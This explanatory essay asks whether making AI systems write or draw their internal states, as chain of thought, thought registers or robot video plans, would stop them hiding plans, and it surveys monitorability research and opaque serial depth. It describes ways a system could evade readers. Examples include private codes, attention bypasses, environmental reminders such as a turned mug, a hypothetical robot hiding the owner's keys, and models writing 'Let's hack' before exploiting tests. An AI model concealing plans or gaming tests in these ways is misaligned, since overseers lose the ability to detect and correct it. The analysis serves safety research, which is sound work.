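# Whether forcing an AI system to externalise its internal states would stop it hiding plans

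## What it means to make a system externalise its internal states

A system externalises its internal states when it turns the numbers it computes with into something a person can read, such as sentences, drawings or frames of video. Some AI safety proposals require a system to write or draw its intermediate states before it can continue thinking or acting. The argument is that if every plan has to appear in this readable output, the system cannot hide one from whoever reads it. That conclusion requires all five of these premises: the system cannot proceed without producing the output (necessity), nothing gets around the output (no bypass), the output means the same to the system and to the reader (shared meaning), the reader can recognise a plan (adequate reader), and all of this remains true as developers continue training the system (stability).

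### Activations, tokens and chains of thought

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. The lists of numbers that a network computes between its input and output, called activations, make up its internal state.

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A forward pass is one run through all the network's layers. Each pass produces one new token, which software adds to the end of the text, and the next pass uses this longer text as its input. Many models write at some length about a problem before answering it, and this text is called the chain of thought (CoT).

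A chain of thought looks like the working a person writes on an exam paper, while activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token at every layer. The reader is the person or program that inspects whatever the system makes readable. For most of the history of neural networks, the reader has had only inputs and outputs to inspect.

### What counts as hiding a plan

Here, a plan is a part of the internal state that specifies a course of future action towards some result and steers what the system goes on to do. The definition requires both conditions, but it does not require consciousness. A model that summarises a crime novel represents a burglary in its activations, but this is not a plan because it does not steer the model's actions. When a robot jerks its gripper back from a hot pan, its internal state steers its behaviour but specifies no course of future action, so that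 state is not a plan either.

A plan is hidden when it steers a system's behaviour but a reader cannot find it in anything the system shows. Often this is because the system is opaque, as when a chess program is about to sacrifice a rook and its programmer cannot see the reason in the numbers. Concealment is deliberate when the plan is left out or disguised because hiding it helps it succeed. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask what the system would show if nobody were reading. A system concealing a plan would show more, while one that is only opaque would show the same amount.

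A translation of activations into words may be good enough to make an opaque system understandable, yet still fail on a system that can succeed only if the translation fails. Anyone who claims that hiding is impossible has to show that the translation works in this harder case too.

### Required representations, side read-outs and reports

An invented household robot with a planner and a motor controller helps to distinguish three designs. The planner is a large neural network that receives the owner's instructions and images from the robot's cameras. The motor controller moves the arms and wheels. In this example, the planner's activations hold a plan to keep the owner at home by dropping the car keys into the flour bin.

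In the strongest proposals, the planner must draw its plan for the next minute as a strip of pictures, and the motor controller receives only that drawing. The controller gets no camera images and none of the planner's activations, so the arm can find the flour bin only if the drawing shows the way. The drawing is a required representation, meaning a human-readable form that the system must produce and that is the only input to its later computation.

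In a different design, the controller takes the planner's activations directly, and a separate decoder turns the same activations into a drawing on a screen in the hall. The drawing may be as good as before, but if the owner unplugs the screen, the robot carries on unchanged. The drawing is a side read-out, a readable description produced alongside a computation that would run the same without it. Natural language autoencoders, pairs of models that translate an activation into text and rebuild the activation from that text alone, normally work this way.

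The owner can also ask the robot what it is about to do, and the robot answers that it is putting away the shopping. This answer is a report, which is another output of the system and can be true, mistaken or deliberately false without affecting where the arm goes next.

Side read-outs and reports can be useful, and a long record of accurate ones is evidence that the next will be accurate too. But they can support only a claim about how often hiding happens, because the robot's movements don't depend on what the words or pictures show. The robot can still carry out its plan when the description is blank or misleading. Only a required representation could support the claim that hiding is impossible, because only in that case does leaving the flour bin out of the picture also keep the arm away from it.

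The required version can itself be strict or lax. In the strict form, the planner loses its activations after each drawing and begins the next minute with only the drawing and new camera images. In the lax form, the planner keeps its activations. The drawing then controls the arm but not the planner's later computation, so a plan for next Tuesday can stay in the activations for days without appearing in any drawing of the coming minute.

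Chain of thought does not fit neatly into any of these designs. It is more than a side read-out, because the text goes back into the model as input and later passes build on it. But the original question also stays in the input, so a model can work out an answer from the question alone, inside its forward passes, and write anything in between.

### Early proposals for readable thought

The idea developed in informal posts on research forums in 2022 and 2023. The posts differ mainly in what is supposed to make the system depend on the text it writes.

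The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a contest for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting an honest account of what a network has worked out when people cannot check the answer. The basic approach was to train a "reporter" that looks at the network's internal state and answers questions about it. The center's *ELK prize results* describes how this can go wrong. The intended reporter is a "direct translator", which puts the network's state into words, but training may instead produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe and gives that as the answer.

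*ELK Sub* (March 2022), a contest entry by a writer using the name Hoagy, proposes making a network depend on its own report. The agent plans by simulating events in a learned model of its surroundings, as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero does. At random moments in training, the procedure interrupts the simulation and the agent has to encode its whole internal state as text, or in later versions as images or video. A second model, the "Synonymizer", rewrites the text in different words with the same meaning. The agent then decodes the rewritten text into activations and resumes the simulation from those alone. An agent that writes poor notes performs badly after the interruption, and so does one that writes in a private code that depends on exact wording, because the paraphrase changes the wording.

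The note is a required representation in the full sense only during those interruptions. In Hoagy's original contest entry, the finished agent produces notes continually, which gives a live read-out, but its computation is not forced through them. The hope was that the agent would keep the habits it learned when forced to rely on notes, even after it was no longer forced to. Hoagy worried that so much detail might be lost in converting to text that the agent would learn a separate, weaker way of working from notes, and that its behaviour in that mode would be a poor guide to its behaviour at full strength. Hoagy also accepted the contest organisers' objection that the agent could hide extra information in normal-looking language, and called it the biggest flaw. A follow-up from April 2022, *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, treats the "strong incentive" to do so as the core problem of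 the set-up.

Like Hoagy's entry, *ELK contest submission*, which Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar co-wrote, tried to make readable text useful. It won a prize in a category for reporters whose output has to be useful to an auxiliary AI.

A stricter version makes the system externalise its internal states all the time. In *AI Transparency*, Jackson proposes "thought registers", modelled on the small memories that hold the data a computer's processor is working on. A thought register would hold the system's current thought. There would be only a few registers, each holding a few kilobits, and all computations and plans would have to go through them. Their contents would be fully readable, which Jackson would achieve by having them written in English. The network would be recurrent only over its registers, so it would carry nothing but their text from one step to the next. At one byte per letter,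 a four-kilobit register would hold 500 characters, or a short paragraph.

Jackson's case rests on a thought experiment about two people. One can read the other's mind faster than the other can think, and holds a button that stops the other at once. To do harm, the watched person must first form the wish, then look for the best method, consider charging at the button, notice that it is too far away, think of a trick instead, and so on. Each step is a separate thought, and the mind reader can press the button at the first. Jackson concludes that the watched person has no chance, even against a much less intelligent watcher, and that in an AI built along these lines "deception is no longer possible".

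This is the boldest form of the claim in the early literature, and it has little support. Jackson relies on introspection ("we all have this subjective experience") to claim that people cannot form a complicated plan in a single moment. Introspection is weak evidence here because it reaches only the thoughts we are aware of, and the question is how much thinking happens outside awareness. For the machine, Jackson proposes training the network to always take several steps to plan, and judges it very unlikely that such a network could do anything competent in one step. Jackson also lists ways the scheme might fail, including that the register language might turn to gibberish in training or acquire double meanings, but expects suitable training objectives to prevent both. The same essay states that there would be "no guarantees of safety" even with a human checking every thought. This is hard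 to reconcile with the sentence about deception, though the two claims partly differ in scope, since a system that cannot deceive can still have bad goals or make bad mistakes.

Researchers had found that existing language models solved more reasoning problems when prompted to work step by step. In August 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed using that written reasoning to supervise models, under the name externalised reasoning oversight. This would let a supervisor see the reasoning that caused an output, rather than the output alone. Lanham did not assume that the written reasoning would be the actual cause, so the first task on the agenda was to develop tests of whether a model's reasoning is "authentic", which a supervisor can do partly by editing the text and watching what changes. The second was to build models that pass those tests. Lanham's ideas included using fewer layers, so that the model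 can do less in a single pass and has to rely on its written reasoning, and training the model against an adversary that tries to extract the final answer from the activations while the reasoning is still under way. Only then would oversight begin, either by blocking actions whose reasoning looks unacceptable or by training the model to reason acceptably. Lanham warned that such training could teach the model to obfuscate.

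Lanham's proposal depends mostly on the reasoning being authentic. If it is, oversight could catch deception and power-seeking. One early commenter replied that checking whether a model's text reflects its internal processing seems to involve all the difficulty of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. Lanham described the first batch of tests as far from foolproof.

Fabien Roger asked whether AI systems would think in text without being forced to. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (March 2023) puts forward three hypotheses about the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks: that they will have language models at their core, that a single forward pass will not be enough to find an effective plan to defeat humanity, and that the models will solve complex tasks by writing English. Roger put the probability that all three hypotheses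 are true at about 20 per cent, given that such systems arrive before 2030.

The second hypothesis is weaker than Lanham's demand for authenticity. It lets a model do a lot of work silently, so long as a dangerous plan takes too much work to do that way. Roger's argument is about serial steps, the operations that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. A forward pass allows roughly as many serial steps as the network has layers, and Roger expected networks to have fewer than 2,000 layers before 2030 because of cost. People take minutes to think up a complex deception, which amounts to more than 100,000 steps, since neurons fire in about a millisecond. Writing lets a model take more steps than one pass allows, because every new token allows another pass. If a model writes 4,000 tokens and only one in ten is useful, it still gets 400 times as many serial steps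 as in a single pass.

The arithmetic is sound, but the number of steps a takeover plan would need is a guess. Roger writes that "2000 steps doesn't feel enough" for such a plan. The comparison with neurons supports this only loosely, because one layer of a large network may accomplish far more than one round of firing in a brain. Roger acknowledges that possibility, and also that heavy use of reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) might produce systems that think in their own language or without text. Even if all three hypotheses hold, Roger says the systems are "not safe by default", because their English could carry information that people cannot read.

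None of these proposals came with a working system. The more recent *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* looks for network designs that push more of the reasoning into text. It responds to the opposite trend, towards models that reason in their activations, or in what researchers call "neuralese".

### Robots that plan in video

A robot already uses the visual form of this idea, though its makers adopted it for other reasons. The robotics company 1X makes NEO, a humanoid robot designed for household use, according to The Robot Report. A user gives NEO a spoken or typed request. A "world model" takes the request and a starting frame of the scene in front of the robot, and generates a video of what is to happen next. The model is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into pictures. 1X trained it first on video from the web, then on footage filmed from a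 human point of view, and finally on records of NEO's own sensors and movements. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, works backwards from the video to compute the movements that would lead from each frame to the next. 1X also uses this network to reject videos that show movements NEO's body could not make. NEO then performs the computed movements.

The approach goes back at least to UniPi, a system from 2023 that the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives as an early example of "predict first, then act". 1X presents it as a way to bring the knowledge contained in video into robot control, so a readable plan comes as a by-product. The equations in *Vidarc* (2025), a system of the same family for robot arms, show the wiring most clearly. In simplified form:

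predicted frame = G(instruction, camera images so far)

action = I(predicted frame)

G is the video generator and I is the inverse dynamics model. The instruction and the real camera images appear in the first line but not the second, just as the motor controller of the hypothetical household robot receives neither.

There is some direct evidence that the commands follow the pictures. *EVA* (2026) compares commands computed from coherent generated video with commands computed from video that contains visual faults. The coherent video gave smooth commands, but where the picture broke up, the commands jumped about, mostly at the gripper and the joints nearest to it. One would expect visual faults to affect movement if the video were a required representation, but not if it were a side read-out.

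*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) defines a faithful robot controller as one whose actions, when carried out, reproduce the change predicted in a generated video. This definition ties the robot's movement to the video, but a reader also needs to know whether the video reveals what the generator computed while producing it.

Other members of the family depart from the two-line form in ways that matter for oversight. In the survey's general description, the second network receives the current camera observation as well as the predicted future, so the drawing is not its only source of information. Some systems pass on a latent representation, a compressed list of numbers, instead of finished frames, which leaves nothing readable between planning and action. *Visual Cue Guided Video Planning for Generalizable Robot Navigation* (2026) does generate frames, but its controller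 works from flow fields, which record how each point of the image shifts from one frame to the next. A person watching the video therefore attends to different features of the frames than the controller uses.

Such robots cope with a changing world by replanning often. That navigation system, for example, predicts a stretch of video, carries out a few actions, takes new camera images and plans again. The invented robot would be clumsier, because its controller works without new camera images for a full minute, but its owner could inspect a minute's worth of plan before anything moved. A robot that replans every few movements leaves a person little time to object, so in practice another program would have to read its plans.

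## The argument that a required representation makes hiding impossible

The early proposals each supply part of a single argument. Jackson's thought registers leave the system no route except its text, Roger argues that a takeover plan takes more steps than a network can do silently, and Hoagy's paraphraser is there to keep the text's meaning ordinary. Stated in full, the argument's five premises are:

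1. Necessity: a dangerous plan takes more computation than the system can do between one representation and the next.
2. No bypass: nothing except the representation carries the system's internal state forward, either to its own later steps or to whatever acts on its behalf.
3. Shared meaning: the system's later computation uses the representation in the sense in which the reader understands it.
4. Adequate reader: if the representation describes a dangerous plan, the reader notices in time.
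5. Stability: the other premises stay true as developers train and redesign the system.

The conclusion is that the system cannot carry out a dangerous plan without the reader noticing it first.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. If planning takes more computation than fits between two representations, the system has to produce a representation before the plan is finished. Nothing else carries its state forward, so it must include the half-finished plan or lose it. Later steps will use the representation's words or pictures in their ordinary sense, so an ordinary reader can find the plan there before the system has finished it. Stability extends this result from the system that developers tested to the one that people use.

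Necessity still matters in the strict version of the household robot, which carries nothing but its drawing from one minute to the next. Only a plan too long to rework every minute has to go into the drawing. Suppose the planner can work out its whole scheme for keeping the owner at home within a single minute. It draws the next minute's movements, loses everything else, looks at the kitchen again and arrives at the same scheme, since the same network with much the same view tends to reach the same result. The scheme can steer the robot all day without ever being drawn. The owner looks at the drawing and sees a hand putting keys into a bin, with no hint of the purpose.

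### What the mathematics gives

The no-bypass premise has an exact counterpart in information theory. Let S be the planner's internal state, R the representation and A the action. The mutual information I(S;A) measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces one's uncertainty about the state. If S affects A only through R, then

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;R)

This is the data-processing inequality. The proof is short. One can add up the information that R and A together give about S in either order, which yields

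I(S;R) + I(S;A|R) = I(S;A) + I(S;R|A)

The bar means "given", so I(S;A|R) is what the action reveals about the state to someone who already knows the representation. Without a bypass, the action reveals nothing more, so that term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(S;A) cannot be larger than I(S;R).

Suppose the planner has chosen one of eight equally likely plans and can tell the controller which one only by holding up one of four coloured cards. Identifying the plan takes three bits, and a card conveys at most two. The controller's best policy is to assign one plan to each card, so it carries out at most four different plans. Each of those has a one-in-eight chance of being the planner's choice, so the controller picks the right plan at most 4 × 1/8, or half, of the time. Without the cards, it would be right one time in eight.

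The figure of one half comes from counting the cards, and the inequality alone would not give it. A display that shows the true plan about 86 per cent of the time, and otherwise one of the other seven at random, also carries two bits, yet a controller that trusts the display will be right far more than half the time. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information is in a sense an average, so it suits repeated use of a channel better than a single look by an adversary. This difference matters for safety because a dangerous plan may need to succeed only once. For a single guess, the better measure is the probability of guessing a secret correctly after seeing the output, which *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) calls the a posteriori vulnerability. The cards raise that probability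 from one in eight to one in two.

Both measures also average over all eight plans, so neither protects against a particular one. The planner could reserve the red card for the flour bin and let the other three cards cover the remaining seven plans. The controller would then be right about the flour bin every time, while still being right at most half the time overall. In practice, the limit on size also hardly constrains the planner. One of Jackson's four-kilobit registers can hold more than a thousand times the three bits in this example, and a strip of pictures can hold far more.

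### Why a limit on information does not make it readable

No term in the inequality refers to a person. If the planner drew a cat wherever it now draws a flour bin, and vice versa, and the controller learned the new convention, I(S;R) would be the same. The arm would go to the flour bin as reliably as before while the owner looked at a picture of a cat. Any one-to-one relabelling leaves I(S;R) unchanged, so plain English and a cipher of it carry equal amounts of information.

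The theorem shows that a plan entirely missing from the representation cannot steer the arm better than chance. It does not show that a plan in the representation takes a form the owner would recognise, which requires shared meaning and an adequate reader.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding limits for programs that monitor a language model's chain of thought. They consider a property Y of the model's output, such as whether code cheats its tests, and ask how much more accurately an ideal monitor can predict Y from the prompt X and the chain of thought Z than from the prompt alone. The improvement is at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X)), where I(Y;Z|X) is the information about Y that the chain of thought adds to the prompt, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). A chain of thought that adds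 no information about cheating therefore cannot help anyone detect it, even if it is highly informative about other features of the output, such as how the program is laid out. If a model needs its written reasoning to do a task, that reasoning must carry information about the answer. Anwar and colleagues prove that carrying information about the output is necessary for useful monitoring but not sufficient.

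Real monitors fall short of the ideal in two ways that correspond closely to shared meaning and an adequate reader. Anwar and colleagues use "information gap" for a monitor's failure to work out what the model will do from what it has written. They use "elicitation error" for a monitor's failure to judge correctly whether the model is cheating, which can happen even when the monitor knows exactly what the model will do. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem in current models, which have limited skill at encoding their reasoning. When the information gap is large, one remedy is to use a copy of the model as the monitor, which removes the gap by construction because the copy interprets the text as the original does. This remedy is less suited to deliberate concealment, since the copy may have the same reasons to hide the model's plans.

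### The need to think aloud and the tendency to do it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues for reading language models' reasoning. It gives two reasons why a model's plans might show up in its chain of thought. One is necessity, meaning that the model cannot succeed at some tasks without writing out its reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design in which information moves up through the layers during a pass and can return to the lower layers only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text, which acts as working memory.

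The other reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write their reasoning down even when they could manage without it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the paper, Korbak (2025) adds that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

Only a need to write out reasoning could guarantee that a model cannot hide its plans, because even a model trying to hide them could not leave the reasoning out and still do the task. A mere tendency to write out reasoning could change. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a model might come to know that someone is monitoring its reasoning, or that a training penalty on length might teach it to skip important steps. Researchers have caught models writing things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of that success came from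 need and how much from tendency.

Korbak and colleagues do not themselves claim a guarantee. Their externalised reasoning property combines an architectural claim, that sufficiently difficult tasks force a transformer to use its chain of thought as working memory, with the claim that "By default, humans can understand this chain of thought". The second claim rests on the fact that models learn from human writing and, as "by default" implies, it could stop being true. They also accept that, even on a hard task, the text might contain only harmless working while the incriminating part stays in the activations. They leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning at all.

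Complexity theory offers some support for the claim that complex planning requires readable steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable step. One of its examples is planning in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits with few serial steps cannot solve this problem in general. But the result concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it cannot show that a particular plan, such as hiding a set of keys, is too long for one pass.

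A chain of thought may also omit things that influenced the answer, even when the model needs it to do the task. In his talk Korbak suggested that researchers overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is, because they study tasks on which models don't need it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested models on tasks that do require it. In one, a model had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses from 22 facts about a patient. Bürger and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without writing, so that the text could not be a justification for an answer it already had. They then sampled many chains of thought with a given fact in the case notes and many with it deleted, and compared how often the model was right. For the language model Qwen3-8B,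 the patient's sex must have influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and an item labelled "query on thyroxine" at least 24 per cent. The written reasoning almost never used either fact.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model had worked through the hard part in writing and then silently added the effect of the patient's sex at the end. They took chains of thought that the model had written without the fact, inserted the fact into the case notes and asked for the answer straight away, keeping the earlier text and activations fixed. The average effect was only about 7 per cent of its original size for the patient's sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine item. Most of the influence must therefore have entered while the model was writing, although the text did not show it.

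These are harmless tasks and fairly small models, with at most 31 billion parameters. A slight lean towards one diagnosis is also very different from a plan with many steps. Bürger and colleagues expect a property to become visible if processing it takes enough consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it, but their experiments do not meet that condition. For the argument here to hold, the model must need to write for the dangerous plan itself, not just for the job in which the plan is embedded.

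### Four strengths of claim

People who say that a readable system could not hide its plans may mean any of four things, which need very different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What one hidden plan would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding is impossible | All five premises, for every dangerous plan and every situation | Refute it |
| Hiding costs capability | A drop in performance whenever the system keeps a plan out of the reader's sight | Refute it only if the system did as well as when it was open |
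| Hiding is unlikely | Tests in a fair sample of the situations the system will meet | Weaken it slightly |
| Hiding has not been seen | A record of inspections | End it |

Jackson makes the impossibility claim, that deception is "no longer possible", which depends on the whole argument. Korbak and colleagues use models' need to externalise their reasoning to support a version of the capability claim, and models' tendency to do so to support the claim that hiding is unlikely.

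The coloured cards illustrate the capability claim. If the planner hides its choice by always holding up the same card, the controller's best success rate falls from one half to one eighth. This deters hiding if the planner needs the higher rate, but an able system may have capability to spare, and hiding a plan may barely reduce performance if the controller can carry it out after a little silent work. The loss measured on one kind of task therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another.

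Inspections that find no hidden plans are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the owner inspects 300 randomly chosen drawings and finds no hidden plan. By the usual statistical standard of 95 per cent confidence, the robot could still be hiding something in up to 1 per cent of its drawings, or about 14 a day if it makes one a minute. Even this figure assumes that the owner would have recognised a hidden plan and that the robot draws in the same way when nobody is checking. Both assumptions are in doubt if the robot may be deliberately concealing its plans.

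### Testing the argument on the household robot

The strict household robot is close to the best case for the argument, but even there every premise faces plausible objections. Hiding keys is a short plan, so it is doubtful that the robot would need to externalise it. The robot may not even need to work the plan out. If developers reward it for completing tasks, and owners who stay at home set more tasks, training could give it a ready-made routine for keeping people in. That routine would be part of the network's fixed settings, so the planner would have no long calculation to interrupt.

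The best-known objection to the no-bypass premise concerns chatbots. *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn't that help?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that deceptive thoughts can flow through a model's attention mechanism without being visible in the words, because attention lets each pass draw on activations from earlier ones. This applies to the lax robot. The strict robot discards its activations, but it still gets new camera images every minute. It could turn the handle of a mug towards the window and treat the mug's position as a reminder when it next looks round the kitchen. The drawing would show a hand turning a mug, and the owner would have no reason to think this meant anything.

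For practical reasons, builders of real robots let information reach the robot's movements by routes other than the generated video. In *Veo-Act* (2026), the network that turns video into movements receives only pairs of generated frames, just as the argument requires. But the same network also produces a signal that switches control to a different kind of model when the robot has to handle an object. That model works directly from camera images and the instruction, so the most delicate movements don't come from the generated video. *IRIS* (2026) notes that most robots of this family plan only in a side view, and examines whether the action network could also use a camera on the robot's hand without the planner having to generate that view. The extra camera would not leak the planner's internal state, but it would let the robot react to things that nobody could see in the plan.

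The drawing would lose its shared meaning if, say, a slight tilt of a teapot came to stand for the flour bin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether a representation is interpretable: check whether readers can use it to answer questions about the system's reasoning, or look at what training optimised it to do. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the second into a standard that developers can apply before training begins. The system must first learn to produce its outputs by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or pictures. Developers must not then add new kinds of output, or train the system to use the existing ones to encode some other type of data. The standard rules out text that training has strongly optimised to encode activations. It also rules out training that sends corrections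 backwards through the representation, adjusting whatever produces it to suit whatever uses it.

Some required representations are at risk of failing that standard from the outset, because the harder developers push a system to fit everything it needs into a representation, the more they reward compact private codes. Hoagy's agent, for example, learns to pack its entire internal state into text, which is very close to training text to encode activations. Closing every bypass around the representation therefore makes it harder to keep its meaning shared between the system and human readers. Hoagy's paraphraser is meant to reduce this problem.

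1X trains NEO's video generator and action network separately, which avoids most of this pressure. But 1X chooses among versions of the generator partly by how closely the movements computed from their videos match recorded movements, so a little selection for usefulness remains. Passing Sheffield and colleagues' standard also would not prove that people can read the representation. A chain of thought that has become illegible through ordinary reinforcement learning still passes, because the standard is based on where a representation came from.

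NEO also provides some evidence that a reader can easily spot obvious mistakes in a generated video but may miss errors in one that looks right. When 1X asked the robot to pull a tissue from a box, the generator sometimes produced a video of it picking up the box instead. Carrying out visibly bad videos almost never worked, and choosing the best of eight videos before the robot moved raised its success rate on the task from 30 to 45 per cent. 1X also found videos in which the task succeeded on screen, but the real hand stopped short of the object or overshot it.

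A reader has only five seconds of video from which to judge the plan, which is enough to show a hand closing on some keys but far too little to show why. The generator takes 11 seconds to produce that video, and computing the movements takes one more.

An adequate reader also has to foresee consequences the robot never considered. For example, a robot clearing a worktop might put an asthma inhaler in a high cupboard. The drawing shows this accurately and there is no plan to harm anyone, so the argument's conclusion holds. But the owner may not be able to reach the inhaler during an attack.

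Whether a readable step stays required depends on what developers gain by dropping it. In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues judge that generating full video every time a robot needs to act takes too much computation. Their system starts from random noise, as other video generators do, but by default it runs the video model only once and passes the model's activations to the network that controls the robot, so no finished picture exists at that point. In their tests, the best setting generally left the video at or near pure noise, so the robot did not need clear pictures to act well. The model can still generate a complete video of the plan for anyone who wants to see it, but the robot no longer uses that video to act.

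## How much computation can bypass the representation

Necessity and no bypass both depend on how a network is wired. If its parts can pass results to one another indefinitely without producing anything readable, the system can work out a plan of any length without revealing it. A standard transformer can pass some results this way, but its wiring limits how long a chain of reasoning can run without readable output.

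### Why a transformer has to write in order to think for long

In a transformer, every token has its own stack of activations, one set for each layer. To compute a token's activations at layer 30, the network uses the layer-29 activations of that token and, through attention, of the tokens before it. Information can therefore stay with the same token or pass to a later one, but either way it moves up a layer. A result first computed at layer 40 can influence layer 41 for any later token, but it can influence layer 5 only through a token the model writes, which the next pass takes as input at the bottom of the network.

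Information can move to later tokens without being written as text, so the no-bypass premise is false if read literally, but each move uses up a layer. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of dependent steps that avoids the text can't be longer than 60 layers, however much text the model has written. A calculation that needs 600 sequential layers has to pass through written tokens at least nine times.

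Each token a model generates also carries little information from its last layer back to its first. The models in Google's open Gemma 3 family choose each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. By comparison, even the smallest of them uses 1,152 numbers per token at every layer.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Layers are a poor unit for comparing designs because it is unclear what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask, for example, whether the operation that rescales a layer's activations is itself a layer. They instead use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires. A gate can combine two numbers, such as by adding them, multiplying them or picking the larger, or apply a fixed function to a single number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest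 path from input to output. If every gate had its own processor, depth would be the time the calculation takes, so it counts only steps that must be done in sequence.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition takes the shallowest:

depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The circuit's size must grow no faster than some fixed power of the network's parameter count. Otherwise, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would make any network look shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate opaque serial depth by marking the readable points in the computation, which for a chatbot are its tokens, and taking the greatest depth between one set of readable points and the next.

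Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces a negative result with zero.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies (1 step), adds four numbers in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
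- The output multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, which makes 3.

The total is 9. The four units of a layer run in parallel, so doubling the number of units in each hidden layer would add only one step to each of the two sums.

The same accounting gives 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model at its maximum text length. Of its 26 layers, 22 attend only to the latest 512 tokens and cost 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text, and each costs 151 + 2·log₂T steps for a text of T tokens, or 181 when T is 32,768. Reading in the input and choosing the output add 48:

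22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

Text length hardly matters, since doubling it adds eight steps. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers and a bound of 11,662.

These figures depend heavily on the counting rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives 5,728 for the smallest model, because it misses some short cuts that a person would spot. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for the same model, because they allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, which lets one gate do several small operations at once. They therefore suggest that developers with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's. The figure of 4,490 also can't be compared directly with Roger's limit of 2,000 layers or the 100,000 rounds of firing in a scheming brain, because a step in this count may be only the addition of two numbers.

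By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, no open chain-of-thought model has a depth above 17,000. Depth on that measure has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. They estimate that if developers kept enlarging ordinary transformers, depth would double only every three or four years. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

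### Designs that lengthen the unreadable stretch

Some designs remove the limit by feeding hidden state back to the lower layers. In the table, which follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, L is the number of layers, T is the length of the text, D is the number of activations per token at each layer, and K is the number of silent reasoning steps.

| Design | What carries hidden state forward | Growth of opaque serial depth |
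|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Attention, always to a higher layer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A state that each token hands to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Final activations, fed back in at the first layer | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | Activations stored from one session to the next | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

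In a recurrent network, information can move from token to token without moving up a layer, so the length of the text adds directly to the depth. Continuous latent reasoning, used in Meta's COCONUT system, replaces written tokens with the network's own activations. If the largest Gemma 3 model reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, the bound on its depth would rise from 11,662 to more than 11 million.

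If a system has unreadable memory, the chain can continue indefinitely, because the system can retrieve a stored item, work on it further and put it back. The lax household robot belongs in this row because it keeps its activations after every drawing. Memory written in ordinary text adds no depth, so a system can remember things and still have a low figure.

Other designs fall in between. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before producing a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues warn of a variant in which different loops share their stored activations, since its depth grows with every token. Mamba looks recurrent because it passes a hidden state from token to token, but it has only moderately more depth than a transformer. Depth is a property of the function, however the machine computes it, and an equivalent parallel calculation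 gives the same result as Mamba's sequential one, much as one can add a thousand numbers in ten stages by pairing them up instead of taking 999 steps in a row.

Sheffield and colleagues exclude the people and computers that a model interacts with from the system they measure. A low figure therefore does not rule out a robot leaving itself reminders in its surroundings, for example by turning a mug towards the window.

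### Whether planning is too deep for one pass

The theoretical support for necessity comes from planning in Markov decision processes, where the planner knows the odds of where each action leads from each situation. The usual method works backwards from the deadline:

V(s, t) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, t+1) ]

V(s, t) is the best total reward the planner can expect from situation s at time t, r is the immediate reward, and p is the probability of moving to situation s′. The values at each time depend on those at the next, so the planner has to compute them in order, working backwards.

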